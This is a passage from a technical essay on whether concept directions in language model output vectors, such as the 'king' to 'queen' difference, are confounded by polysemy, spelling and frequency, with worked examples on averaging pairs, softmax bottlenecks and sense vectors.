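is the average log-odds of "queen" against "king" over those contexts. If "king" is generally the more common word, this average will usually be negative. A model without a separate frequency setting for each token has to store this in the vectors themselves, so the difference between two words normally includes a difference in how common they are.

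### Averaging over many pairs

The most obvious reply to Nguyen and Leng is that a concept need not be defined by one pair. Park and colleagues define it by a set of pairs, and the set for male to female also contains pairs such as "man" and "woman". A reading must fit every pair in the set. Nguyen and Leng's two rival readings do not, because "man" and "woman" are not playing cards and do not begin with "k" and "q".

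Nguyen and Leng rely on the same remedy. Their method computes directions from hidden states, but when they tested it on the male-to-female contrast, they took the word pairs from Park and colleagues and gave the model each word followed by a space. On its own, "king" could mean a monarch or a card, so any ambiguity of sense has to cancel out across the pairs, as it does with output vectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues noted in 2016 that "man" can be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people of either sex, so they combined several gendered pairs. They gave three reasons why the vector differences between paired words are not parallel: each pair has its own stereotypes, some words are polysemous, and word counts in a finite sample are noisy. Even so, the differences for ten gendered pairs had a clear common direction. One direction accounted for much more of the variation among them than any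 other, and the drop after it was far steeper than for ten random vectors.

They also tested the pairs individually. Crowdworkers listed words that they considered male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and the researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each sex. They then classified each word by which member of a pair its vector was closer to. They classified 92% of the words correctly with "she" and "he" and 90% with "woman" and "man", so the extra senses of "man" seem to have had little effect on accuracy. The worst pair was "Mary" and "John", with 75%. The test is coarse because a word only has to fall on the right side, so a direction can do well while being quite far from the ideal one.

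How much averaging helps depends on whether the pairs have their errors in common, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that the difference for each pair is a vector $u$ of length 1, which represents the concept, plus an error of length 2 at right angles to $u$. Suppose also that the errors of different pairs are at right angles to one another, as independent errors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. In the mean of $n$ pairs, $u$ keeps its length and the error shrinks to $2/\sqrt{n}$. The angle between the mean and $u$ is therefore

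$$\theta_n = \arctan\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

A single pair is about 63 degrees from the concept, closer to perpendicular than to parallel. With 11 pairs, the number Park and colleagues had for male to female, the angle falls to about 31 degrees.

Now give every pair the same additional unwanted component, with length 0.5 and at right angles to everything else. Averaging does not shrink it at all, and the angle becomes

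$$\theta_n = \arctan\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}+0.25},$$

which never falls below $\arctan 0.5$, or about 27 degrees.

| Number of pairs | Angle with independent errors only | Angle with a shared component of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63° | 64° |
| 4 | 45° | 48° |
| 11 | 31° | 38° |
| 63 | 14° | 29° |
| 1,000 | 4° | 27° |

The shared component is barely noticeable with one pair, but it accounts for most of the error with 63, the most that Park and colleagues had for any concept. Beyond that, adding more pairs would help very little. The lengths in this example are invented, and the true lengths presumably vary by concept.

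A shared component is also hard to notice because it makes the pairs agree with one another. Park and colleagues compared each pair with the mean of the others. In the example with 11 pairs, this method gives a cosine of 0.38 without the shared component and 0.42 with it, so the contaminated set looks slightly better.

Nguyen and Leng's two rival readings, the change from "k" to "q" and the step down in card rank, are easy to reduce by averaging. Among male-to-female word pairs, only "king" and "queen" differ in these ways, so in a mean of 11 pairs each difference keeps only one eleventh of its original length.

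Confounds that many gendered pairs share are more worrying. English often forms the female word by adding a suffix, as in "actress", "waitress", "hostess" and "goddess". The female word is then also longer and usually rarer. The suffix can affect the mean difference even if only some pairs have it. If 5 of 11 pairs had a suffix component of length 1.1 and the other 6 had none, the mean over all 11 would contain the 0.5 assumed in the table.

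Word pairs can also share a pattern of polysemy. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that "actor" is the default word and "actress" the marked one. An actor can be a performer of either sex, just as "man" can mean humanity. If most of the male words in a list have a general sense that their female partners lack, the mean contains a contrast between general and specific, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not remove it. Differences in sense can therefore survive averaging, as differences in spelling and frequency do. Adding pairs with the opposite pattern should help, such as "widower" and "widow", where the male word has the suffix and is the rarer of the two.

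It isn't clear how large these shared components are in LLaMA-2. The suffix probably doesn't dominate, since steering towards female words also raised "lady" and "woman".

The evidence about frequency is better. Park and colleagues estimated a direction from common words to rarer synonyms, such as from "bad" to "terrible". Under the ordinary Euclidean inner product, this direction overlapped considerably with many concepts that should be separable from it. The overlaps were much smaller under the causal inner product.

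This helps with steering more than with measurement. The steering vector for a concept is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, so its effect on the odds of a rare word against a common one is proportional to the causal inner product of the concept and frequency directions. When that product is small, steering does little to favour rare words. Measuring a concept uses $\bar\gamma_W$ itself, so any frequency component in it still affects the result.

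Another option is to remove the confound before averaging. Wang and colleagues subtracted one of the dominant directions in a set of GloVe vectors, where earlier work had found a lot of information about word frequency, before computing and removing the gender direction. They tested the result on a task in which a system decides whom a pronoun refers to. On one type of sentence, the gap in accuracy score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases was 19.7 points after ordinary gender removal and 7.7 points with the extra step. This suggests that something other than gender had distorted the original direction. The evidence that this was frequency is weaker, because they tried subtracting several directions and kept the one that reduced bias the most.

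One can also compare directions from sources that are unlikely to have the same confounds. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) describes a gender direction computed from personal names, which had a dot product of 0.809 with a direction from gendered word pairs. For vectors of length 1, this is an angle of about 36 degrees. Common first names rarely end in "-ess", so the similarity is good evidence that the suffix does not account for most of the word-pair direction. The remaining angle could come from confounds shared within either list, or from lists that are too short. In the worked example without any shared component, directions from two separate lists of 17 pairs would also have a cosine of about 0.81.

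Averaging therefore resolves Nguyen and Leng's example but not the general concern behind it. A set of pairs identifies a single concept only to the extent that the pairs have nothing else in common, which depends on who compiled the list and which language it is in.

### Restricting the contexts

A defender of the pair could instead apply the measurement theorem to it only in contexts about a monarch. When Park and colleagues explain the theorem in words, they suppose that the output is "king" or "queen" and add in brackets that the context might be about a monarch, but they do not make this a condition.

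Within those contexts, the reply works. If the text is about a monarch, the output "queen" implies a woman, so the log-odds of the two tokens do measure sex. Even the spelling does no harm, because "the female word" and "the word beginning with q" pick out the same one of the two. In terms of vectors, suppose that the difference is $g + r$, where $g$ represents sex and $r$ represents card rank. Then

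$$\lambda\cdot(g+r) = \lambda\cdot g + \lambda\cdot r.$$

In texts about monarchs, nothing depends on card rank, so the card component's contribution, $\lambda\cdot r$, should be roughly constant. Differences between contexts then reflect sex.

Restricting the claim to contexts about monarchs makes it narrower than the theorem, which is stated for every hidden state. It also excludes the context about a deck of cards on which Park and colleagues used "king" and "queen". Someone would have to decide which contexts are about monarchs. A person can do this for a short list of sentences, but arbitrary text would require a separate way to detect the sense of a word that the model has not yet produced.

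Restricting the contexts does not improve steering. A steering vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every context, so any component that raises the log-odds of words starting with q or of low playing cards does so equally in a history of England and in a poker manual. Choosing suitable contexts only makes it less likely that such words had a substantial probability before steering.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, have a more systematic way of bringing in the context. In their model of how text arises, an output does not have to determine the concepts behind it. They write $c^*$ for the likeliest combination of concepts given both the context $x$ and the output $y$, and measure the remaining uncertainty by

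$$\epsilon = 1 - P(c = c^* \mid x, y).$$

In a chess commentary, $\epsilon$ can be close to zero for "king" even though the token alone does not determine its sense. Liu and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon$ is small and some further conditions hold, the hidden state is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This result supports the linear representation hypothesis, which apparently doesn't need the one-concept-per-token assumption.

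The theorem gives no interpretation of the difference between "king" and "queen". Among other conditions, it requires that the tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same things about the concepts, and these two differ too sharply in what they imply about sex.

### Splitting the difference into components

The last reply is to accept all three of Nguyen and Leng's readings. The difference between "king" and "queen" may be a sum of components for sex, spelling, card rank and so on, in which case a researcher only needs to take out the right one. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) includes a postulate of this kind, that each output vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors plus an offset that carries no meaning.

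The difference between king and queen is probably best described as a sum of contrasts. This explains how one vector can have several correct interpretations, and why steering with a mixture of pairs can still mostly change the sex. But knowing that the difference is a sum isn't enough to identify its parts, because if $g + r$ is one way to split it, then $(g+v)+(r-v)$ is another for any vector $v$.

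Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, ran into this problem with single words. They argue that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying. They point out that infinitely many sets of sense vectors would give the same sum, even if the weights were known. To find the senses, they had to use other words as well, such as "shoe" and "jacket" for the garment.

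The same approach works on the cards, at least on paper. A queen is one rank below a king and differs from it in sex. A jack is one rank below a queen and differs from it in sex the other way. If sex and rank are the only differences, and each step in rank adds the same vector $r$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}) &= g + r,\\
\gamma(\text{jack})-\gamma(\text{queen}) &= -g + r.
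\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives

$$g = \gamma(\text{queen}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma(\text{king})+\gamma(\text{jack})\big).$$

In principle, adding the token "jack" is enough to separate sex from rank. The assumptions behind this would fail in a real model, because "jack" is also a first name, a device for lifting cars and a kind of socket, and it starts with a different letter from "king" and "queen". Cancelling these differences would require a larger set of words, though a set chosen to cancel particular confounds should work better than a simple list of male and female pairs.

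*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that near-orthogonality is common in these spaces, so finding the components at right angles would not show that they had been separated correctly.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) give more direct evidence that meaning and spelling can be separated. They used two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7B, one that copies the meanings of words and one that copies the literal tokens. When they transformed hidden states with the weights of the meaning heads and then computed analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", the nearest neighbour was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original hidden states. With the token heads, they could do arithmetic on word forms instead, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" to get "dancing".

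This result concerns hidden states, and showing that output vectors split in the same way would take further work. If they do, the method should help separate the contrast between male and female from the contrast between "k" and "q". It would probably not help with the playing cards, since the monarch and the card are both meanings of "king".

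## What one output vector can express for a word with several senses

The model has to predict the token whichever sense the writer has in mind, so a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its senses, and the logarithm applies to that sum. The log-odds of "king" and "queen" are therefore not, in general, a weighted average of the log-odds for monarchs and those for playing cards, even if the difference between the two tokens is a sum of contrasts.

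### Adding up the senses

Let $s$ be the sense in which the text will use its next word. The model cannot produce "queen" the monarch and "queen" the card at the same time, so the probability of the token is a sum:

$$P(\text{queen}\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(\text{queen}\mid s,x).$$

The first factor is the probability that the text continues in sense $s$, and the second is the probability of "queen" if it does. The log-odds of the two tokens are the logarithm of a ratio of two such sums:

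$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\log\frac{\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(\text{queen}\mid s,x)}{\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(\text{king}\mid s,x)}.$$

A story about a card game at court might reach a point where the next word must be "king" or "queen" and is equally likely to mean a monarch or a card. In this example, "queen" has a probability of 0.9 if the word means a monarch and 0.5 if it means a card.

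| Sense | "queen" | "king" |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Card | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The log-odds of the tokens are $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. They are $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, within the monarch sense and 0 within the card sense. The average over the two senses is about 1.10. Applying the measurement theorem here would give a probability of 0.7 that the ruler is female, but the correct probability for monarchs is 0.9, and the question doesn't apply to cards.

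The gap can get much larger. Suppose the story makes it certain that any monarch it mentions next is a woman. The log-odds for monarchs are then infinite, and so is the average over senses. The log-odds of the tokens only rise to $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, because "king" keeps its 0.25 from the cards. (This also happens to be about 1.10.)

A change of topic can also be mistaken for a change in the person's likely sex. If the probability of the monarch sense rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the probability of "queen" rises from 0.70 to 0.86, although a monarch is no more likely to be female than before. The probabilities within each sense also can't be recovered from the total. A probability of 0.7 for "queen" could come from 0.9 and 0.5 in two equally likely senses, from 1.0 and 0.4, or from 0.7 in both.

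There is an average that does give the right answer, but it is an average of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\sum_s P(s\mid \text{king},x)\,\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid s,x)}{P(\text{king}\mid s,x)}.$$

The weights are the probabilities of the senses given that the word is "king". In the example, the two senses were equally likely to begin with, but the monarch sense gets a weight of 1/6 and the card sense gets 5/6. The odds are therefore $\tfrac16\cdot 9+\tfrac56\cdot 1\approx 2.33$, which equals 0.7/0.3.

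A model can still predict the pair correctly. The layers before the last hidden state are nonlinear, so they can compute the sum and set $\lambda(x)$ so that its dot product with the difference vector is 0.85. If the difference vector is $g+r$, for sex and card rank, the product still splits into $\lambda\cdot g$ and $\lambda\cdot r$, but these two numbers need not be the log-odds within the two senses, or any fixed mixture of them. A model can produce any log-odds for a single pair of tokens, but the log-odds it can produce are restricted when the output vectors of several tokens depend on one another.

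### The parallelogram limit

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, describe a restriction of this kind. Suppose that the output vectors of four words form an exact parallelogram:

$$\gamma(\text{king})+\gamma(\text{woman})=\gamma(\text{queen})+\gamma(\text{man}).$$

Multiplying by the hidden state shows that the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". Taking exponentials and dividing both sides by the square of the softmax sum gives

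$$P(\text{king}\mid x)\,P(\text{woman}\mid x)=P(\text{queen}\mid x)\,P(\text{man}\mid x)\quad\text{for every context } x.$$

Their example is a sentence about a jester who was wondering whether to bow to the woman or the king first and has now decided on one of them. A good model would give "king" and "woman" a probability of about 0.4 each. Their product is 0.16, so "queen" and "man" must also have a product of 0.16, and two positive numbers with that product add up to at least 0.8. All four probabilities would then sum to at least 1.6, which is impossible. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, they can have at most 0.25 each, and at that limit "queen" and "man" also have 0.25 each.

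The two differences don't need to be equally long. Park and colleagues' definition of a concept direction requires "woman" minus "man" to be a positive multiple of "queen" minus "king". If it is, "woman" is less likely than "man" whenever "queen" is less likely than "king", so "king" can't be more likely than "queen" while "woman" is more likely than "man". A model with a perfect male-to-female direction therefore could not predict the jester's choice well.

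This differs from an older result about the softmax. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows. If the hidden state has $d$ dimensions and $d$ is less than the rank minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates this argument. A large enough hidden state removes the older problem but not the parallelogram, which depends only on how the output vectors are related. Chang and McCallum expect training to produce such relations, because contexts that favour "queen" over "king" usually favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree.

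They also prove, more generally, that if the output vectors of a set of words are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin, the set contains some group of words whose logits can never all be positive and higher than those of the remaining words. The simplest case is three vectors on a line. The middle word's logit always lies between the other two, so the two outer words cannot both rank above it.

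In a real model, the parallelogram is only approximate. Let $e$ be the amount by which it fails to close:

$$e=\gamma(\text{king})+\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{man}),\qquad \frac{P(\text{king}\mid x)\,P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{queen}\mid x)\,P(\text{man}\mid x)}=\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot e).$$

For "king" and "woman" to have probability 0.4 each and the other two words 0.01 each, the ratio must be 1,600, so $\lambda(x)\cdot e$ must be about 7.4. This is possible if $e$ is long enough. Chang and McCallum accept this but argue that training may not find the right hidden state, and that the best state for these four words may give wrong probabilities for other words.

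The probabilities they show for GPT-2 fit this approximate picture. "King" gets 0.70, "queen" 0.15, "woman" 0.05 and "man" 0.02. The parallelogram is far from exact, since "king" times "woman" is 0.035 and "queen" times "man" is 0.003, but "queen" ranks above "woman". Chang and McCallum's conference poster puts the king before the woman in the sentence. In that version, "woman" gets 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1, and "king" is not among the top three. An exact parallelogram would give "king" 0.04.

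For a larger test, they took sets of four words that form analogies and put two words from each set into sentences where either could come next. They trained GPT-2 Small further on these sentences without changing its output vectors, then tested it on new word pairs. Some pairs were diagonals of the parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", and others were edges, such as "king" and "queen". They measured perplexity, which is 2 when a model is as uncertain as in an even choice between two words. On the validation set, perplexity was 2.30 for diagonals and 2.11 for edges. With a modified output layer that the equation does not restrict, it was 1.75 for diagonals and 1.87 for edges, so diagonals were no longer harder.

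This is good evidence that the limit affects predictions, at least in a small model from 2019. But for family words, which include "king" and "queen", the same modification only lowered the perplexity on diagonals from 2.95 to 2.82, so something else must also make those words difficult.

The modified layer is a mixture of softmaxes, an idea from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The model derives several vectors $f_k$ from its hidden state, computes a full set of token probabilities with each, and averages them with weights $\pi_k$ that depend on the context:

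$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\frac{\exp(f_k(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f_k(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

This has the same form as the sum over senses. One component could predict monarchs and another playing cards, each with its own odds of "queen" against "king", but the components need not match senses. In such a model, the log-odds of two tokens are no longer a linear function of the hidden state, so the measurement theorem does not apply.

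The overall benefit was small. Using three softmaxes lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity on web text from 18.72 to 18.63 and raised the running time per batch from 84 to 130 milliseconds. Chang and McCallum's own extension reached 18.29, and its gains were three to five times larger in the most ambiguous 5 to 10% of contexts than in the rest. They also mention models with several output vectors per word, which address polysemy more directly but need many more parameters.

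### Why card games are usually unaffected

The jester's dilemma involves no polysemy, since "king" and "woman" each have a single relevant sense. Polysemy causes the problem again in chess commentaries, where "king" and "queen" refer to pieces, because in an exact parallelogram the odds of "queen" against "king" also determine the odds of "woman" against "man".

In practice this constraint rarely matters. Suppose that at some point in a text about a poker game, the next word is "king" with probability 0.6 and "queen" with probability 0.3. "Man" must then be twice as likely as "woman", though nothing in the game justifies this. Probabilities of 0.002 for "man" and 0.001 for "woman" satisfy the equation, since 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.3 × 0.002, and both words are then too unlikely for anyone to notice the unjustified ratio.

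The model can always make "man" and "woman" unlikely in this way. As long as "queen" minus "king" is not parallel to "king" minus "man", there is a vector $v$ with

$$v\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=0\quad\text{and}\quad v\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{king})-\gamma(\text{man})\big)>0.$$

Adding $v$ to the hidden state raises the odds of "king" over "man" and of "queen" over "woman" by the same factor, because the four words' vectors form a parallelogram. The odds between "king" and "queen" stay the same, as do the odds between "man" and "woman". A model can therefore use $v$ to control whether the next word is a card or an ordinary person without changing the odds between the cards.

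The restriction matters only when words from both pairs are plausible as the next word, for example when a sentence could continue with either the name of the card on the table or a word for the person who played it. Such sentences are much rarer than sentences about cards.

### Word vectors as sums of sense vectors

The sum over senses concerns probabilities, and it leaves open what the vector of a polysemous word looks like. Arora and colleagues' claim that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of sense vectors comes with a formula for the weights. Imagine that someone labels every "tie" in a corpus as a garment or a drawn match, then trains a separate vector for each label while keeping all other vectors fixed. If the two senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the theory predicts that

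$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{garment}}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{match}}.$$

In Arora and colleagues' model of text, one fixed matrix converts the average vector of the words around any given word into the vector for that word. For "tie", the average over all occurrences is the average for the garment and the average for the match, weighted by how often each occurs. A matrix preserves weighted averages, so the vector for "tie" is the same weighted average of the vectors the two senses would have separately. To check the model, they fitted the matrix on two thirds of the words and used it to predict GloVe vectors for the rest. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of about 0.95, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix.

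Applied to "king" and "queen", the formula gives weights for the contrasts in their difference. Suppose that both words have only the monarch and card senses, and that "king" means a monarch in a fraction $a$ of its uses and "queen" in a fraction $b$. Writing $m$ for monarch and $c$ for card,

$$v_{\text{queen}}-v_{\text{king}}=b\,(v_{\text{queen}}^m-v_{\text{king}}^m)+(1-b)(v_{\text{queen}}^c-v_{\text{king}}^c)+(b-a)(v_{\text{king}}^m-v_{\text{king}}^c).$$

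The first two terms are the expected contrasts between two monarchs and between two cards. The last term is the difference in topic between monarchy and card games. It appears whenever a larger share of one word's uses refer to a monarch, even if each sense of "king" has an exact counterpart for "queen". If "king" means a monarch 90% of the time and "queen" 80%, this term has a weight of −0.1.

Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find the sense vectors. They looked for about 2,000 vectors of length 1, which they call atoms of discourse, such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. The algorithm alternates between choosing atoms for every word and adjusting the atoms to reduce the total squared error. Because there are far fewer atoms than words, many words share each atom. An atom that helps reconstruct "trousers" and "waistcoat" can also represent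 the garment sense of "tie".

Four of the five atoms for "tie" lie near words for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring. The fifth lies near words for opera singers and is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say this often happens with the last atom or two. Allowing more atoms per word mostly adds noise.

They tested the weighted sum in two ways. In one, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words of each pair throughout Wikipedia with a single made-up word, and trained new vectors. Each made-up word then had two senses with known vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs, which used about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

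The other test used real polysemous words, with a vector for each sense built from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. A random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against the nearest combination of three other random vectors. This comparison is generous, though, because vectors built from a word's definitions and examples would probably resemble the word's own vector anyway. The test also allows any weights in the combination, so it doesn't show that the weights match how often each sense is used.

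The made-up words are stronger evidence, but their senses are unrelated, like those of "bank". The monarch and card senses share much of their vocabulary, which should make their sense vectors harder to tell apart.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the recovered senses could help match words with meanings. They gave their program a word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and had it choose four. On average, 65% of its choices were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers did about as well.

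All of these tests used stand-alone word vectors, so they don't show that the output vectors of current language models have the same structure. There is some reason to expect a similar structure, because Arora and colleagues assume that the probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(c\cdot v_w)$, where $c$ represents the current topic. This is the softmax formula with a topic in place of the hidden state $\lambda(x)$. But their topic changes slowly and covers several neighbouring words, whereas a language model computes $\lambda(x)$ for a single position.

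Frequency-weighted averages would also make poor predictions. Suppose we replaced a model's separate tokens for the two senses of "tie" with a single token whose output vector was halfway between theirs. If the hidden states stayed the same, the logit of "tie" would be the average of the two old logits, and its probability would be roughly the geometric mean of the two old probabilities. In a text about clothes, the old probabilities might be 0.1 for the garment and 0.00001 for a drawn match. The correct total is just over 0.1, but the geometric mean is 0.001. Training would have to correct this by changing the hidden states or moving the output vector. Output vectors may still be weighted sums of some kind, but Arora and colleagues' exact weights seem unlikely.

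### What theories of linear structure assume

Theories of why concept directions exist have to specify how concepts produce tokens, and most of them allow each token only one sense. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, every combination of concept values has its own token, so the sum over a token's senses has a single term. The probability of "king" is the probability of its combination.

Jiang and colleagues give two explanations for linear structure. In one, every pair for a concept has the same fixed log-odds in all contexts that leave the concept open. The difference vectors are then parallel, apart from components that cannot be detected in those contexts. Independent concepts meet this condition, but "king" and "queen" do not once chess and cards are included. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition restrictive even without polysemy.

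Their other explanation relies on gradient descent. Some contexts determine the concept's value, so one member of each pair has zero probability. With the vectors for these contexts held fixed, training moves the difference between each pair's vectors towards the same direction, the one that best separates the two kinds of context. This explanation doesn't need the condition on log-odds, but it still gives each token one fixed value for the concept, so the theory would need a second token for "king" to include the playing card.

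*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models how often words occur near one another. In this model, each word has one list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal. Let $M(i,j)$ be the number of times words $i$ and $j$ occur together, divided by the number expected by chance. The model assumes that $M(i,j)$ is a product with one factor for each attribute, so its logarithm is a sum over attributes. Word vectors built from $\log M$ then satisfy analogies exactly.

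They name polysemous words such as "bank" as a limitation, and a short calculation shows why. Counts for the different senses add up, so

$$M(\text{bank},j)=\sum_s \frac{f_s}{f}\,M(\text{bank}_s,j),$$

where $f_s/f$ is the share of uses with sense $s$. The logarithm of this sum does not split into one term per attribute. Vectors built from $M$ itself would be exact weighted averages of sense vectors, with the same weights as in Arora and colleagues' formula. But the analogies are exact only for $\log M$, and $\log M$ also gave better analogies in Korchinski and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia. Senses add up as probabilities, whereas attributes add up as logarithms, so in general one set of vectors cannot fit both exactly.

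Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies survive random noise and the removal of 85% of the words. This robustness may not extend to polysemy, because a second sense changes all of a word's counts systematically. If only a few words were polysemous, the attribute directions would probably survive and those words would be exceptions to the pattern, but many common English words have several senses.

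Liu and colleagues, who drop the one-to-one assumption, begin with a sum over concepts, $P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)$. To get from this sum to a linear result, they rewrite it as

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid y)\big[\log P(c\mid x)+\log P(y\mid c)-\log P(c\mid x,y)\big].$$

The first term is a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the concepts. The weights, $P(c\mid y)$, are the same in every context, so this term is linear. The second term does not depend on the context. The last term accounts for the difference between an average of logarithms and the logarithm of a sum, and it varies with the context.

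The linear result requires the last term to cancel between tokens, so the context and the token together must almost determine the concepts. This is a weaker form of the one-concept-per-token assumption. It holds for a poker manual but not for the story about a card game at court, where "queen" means the monarch with probability 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and the card with probability of about 0.36.

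As the theory predicts, concepts in the simulations became easier to read from the hidden state with a linear classifier when the text revealed more about them. The tests on real models used the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, so those tests did not examine polysemous words separately.

Liu and colleagues also use their theory to explain why "man" minus "woman" resembles "king" minus "queen" when each word is represented by its hidden state. They assume that the two words in each pair differ mainly in gender. Their explanation requires the input alone to determine nearly all the concepts, but the single word "king" doesn't determine whether it means a monarch or a card.

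## How ambiguity in a concept direction is detected

One has to measure whether a particular concept direction mixes several readings. The most common tests check whether the pairs used to construct the direction agree with one another. A mixed direction can fail such a test, but so can a sound one, and a mislabeled direction can pass.

### Agreement among word pairs

To test a concept, Park and colleagues leave out each of its pairs in turn. They average the differences of the remaining pairs, scale the average to length 1, and take its causal inner product with the difference of the pair they left out:

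$$p_i=\big\langle \bar\gamma_{W,(-i)},\ \gamma(y_i(1))-\gamma(y_i(0))\big\rangle_C .$$

Leaving the pair out matters because a difference usually resembles an average that contains it. Even if eleven differences of equal length are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30, with their average.

For comparison, Park and colleagues project the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs onto the same concept direction. If the listed pairs share a direction, their values of $p_i$ lie well above most of the random values. A listed pair that falls among the random values may have a different reading from the rest of the list. If nearly all the listed pairs fall there, the list has no common direction.

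The paper reports a failure for thing⇒part, which has 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This is the sole exception in the main text, but the appendix wording is "some concepts, such as" this one, so there may be borderline cases. The parts of different things have little in common, which could explain the result. Thing⇒colour, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", apparently passed.

The colour list may have passed only because its second words are all colours. Every difference therefore contains the change from an ordinary noun to a colour word, which is enough to make the pairs agree even if the output vectors contain no information about which colour an ant is. Shuffling the partners, so that "ant" is paired with the colour of something else, tests this. If the shuffled pairs agree about as well as the real ones, the direction represents a change from one class of words to another, not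 a relation between partners. Shuffling doesn't affect the direction itself, because the average difference is the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first. Finding only a change of class is less of a problem for male⇒female, since that is all the label describes.

It is also easier to beat random pairs than it might seem. The causal inner product uses the inverse covariance of the output vectors, which fixes the spread of the random values in advance. If both tokens are random draws from the vocabulary, the projection of their difference has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, whatever the concept. The difference itself has an average squared length of $2d$, so its typical length in LLaMA-2, where $d$ is 4,096, is about 90. Suppose that the difference for a real pair also has this length and that its projection is $k$ standard deviations above zero. Its cosine with the concept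 direction is then

$$\frac{k\sqrt2}{\sqrt{2d}}=\frac{k}{\sqrt d}=\frac{k}{64}.$$

At five standard deviations, a cosine of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that the concept direction accounts for only 0.6% of the squared length of the difference. A pair can therefore pass the test easily even when the difference consists mostly of other contrasts.

A low score can have causes other than ambiguity. Some lists have so few pairs that their averages are noisy: pronoun⇒possessive has 4 and adding "un-" to an adjective has 5, compared with 63 for plurals. Tokens that also begin longer words, such as the French "est", add more noise. The value of $p_i$ also grows with the length of the difference vector, so a short difference can score lower than a long one that is less well aligned. Using a cosine would remove this effect of length.

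Research on stand-alone word vectors met a similar difficulty earlier. For the question "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?", the analogy test that Mikolov and colleagues used, with all vectors scaled to length 1, picks the word $x$ with the highest value of

$$x\cdot b-x\cdot a+x\cdot c .$$

A word can score well on this test just by being close to $b$ and $c$. For example, in "car ($a$) is to cars ($b$) as mole ($c$) is to what?", if "car" and "cars" have almost the same vector, then $b-a$ is nearly zero and the test returns the nearest neighbour of "mole", excluding the words in the question. This is quite likely to be "moles", which is correct, but it doesn't show that the two singular-to-plural differences are parallel.

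*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) describes the standard analogy score as a mixture of shared direction and closeness between matched words. It credits several earlier papers with showing this, including *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2016), which evaluated vector differences as a way of learning relations between words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) split the test into its components and proposed two new metrics. It concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors still encode linguistic regularities.

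Results also depend on the choice of words. GloVe's accuracy fell from 75% to below 30% on the BATS benchmark, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the model, the dataset and the relation all affect whether linear structure appears. Park and colleagues based 18 of their 27 lists on BATS, including the one for male⇒female. Their good results are compatible with GloVe's poor ones because they used a different model, and because a word pair can agree with an average direction that is much too imprecise to single out the right word from a whole vocabulary.

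### Measuring the rival readings

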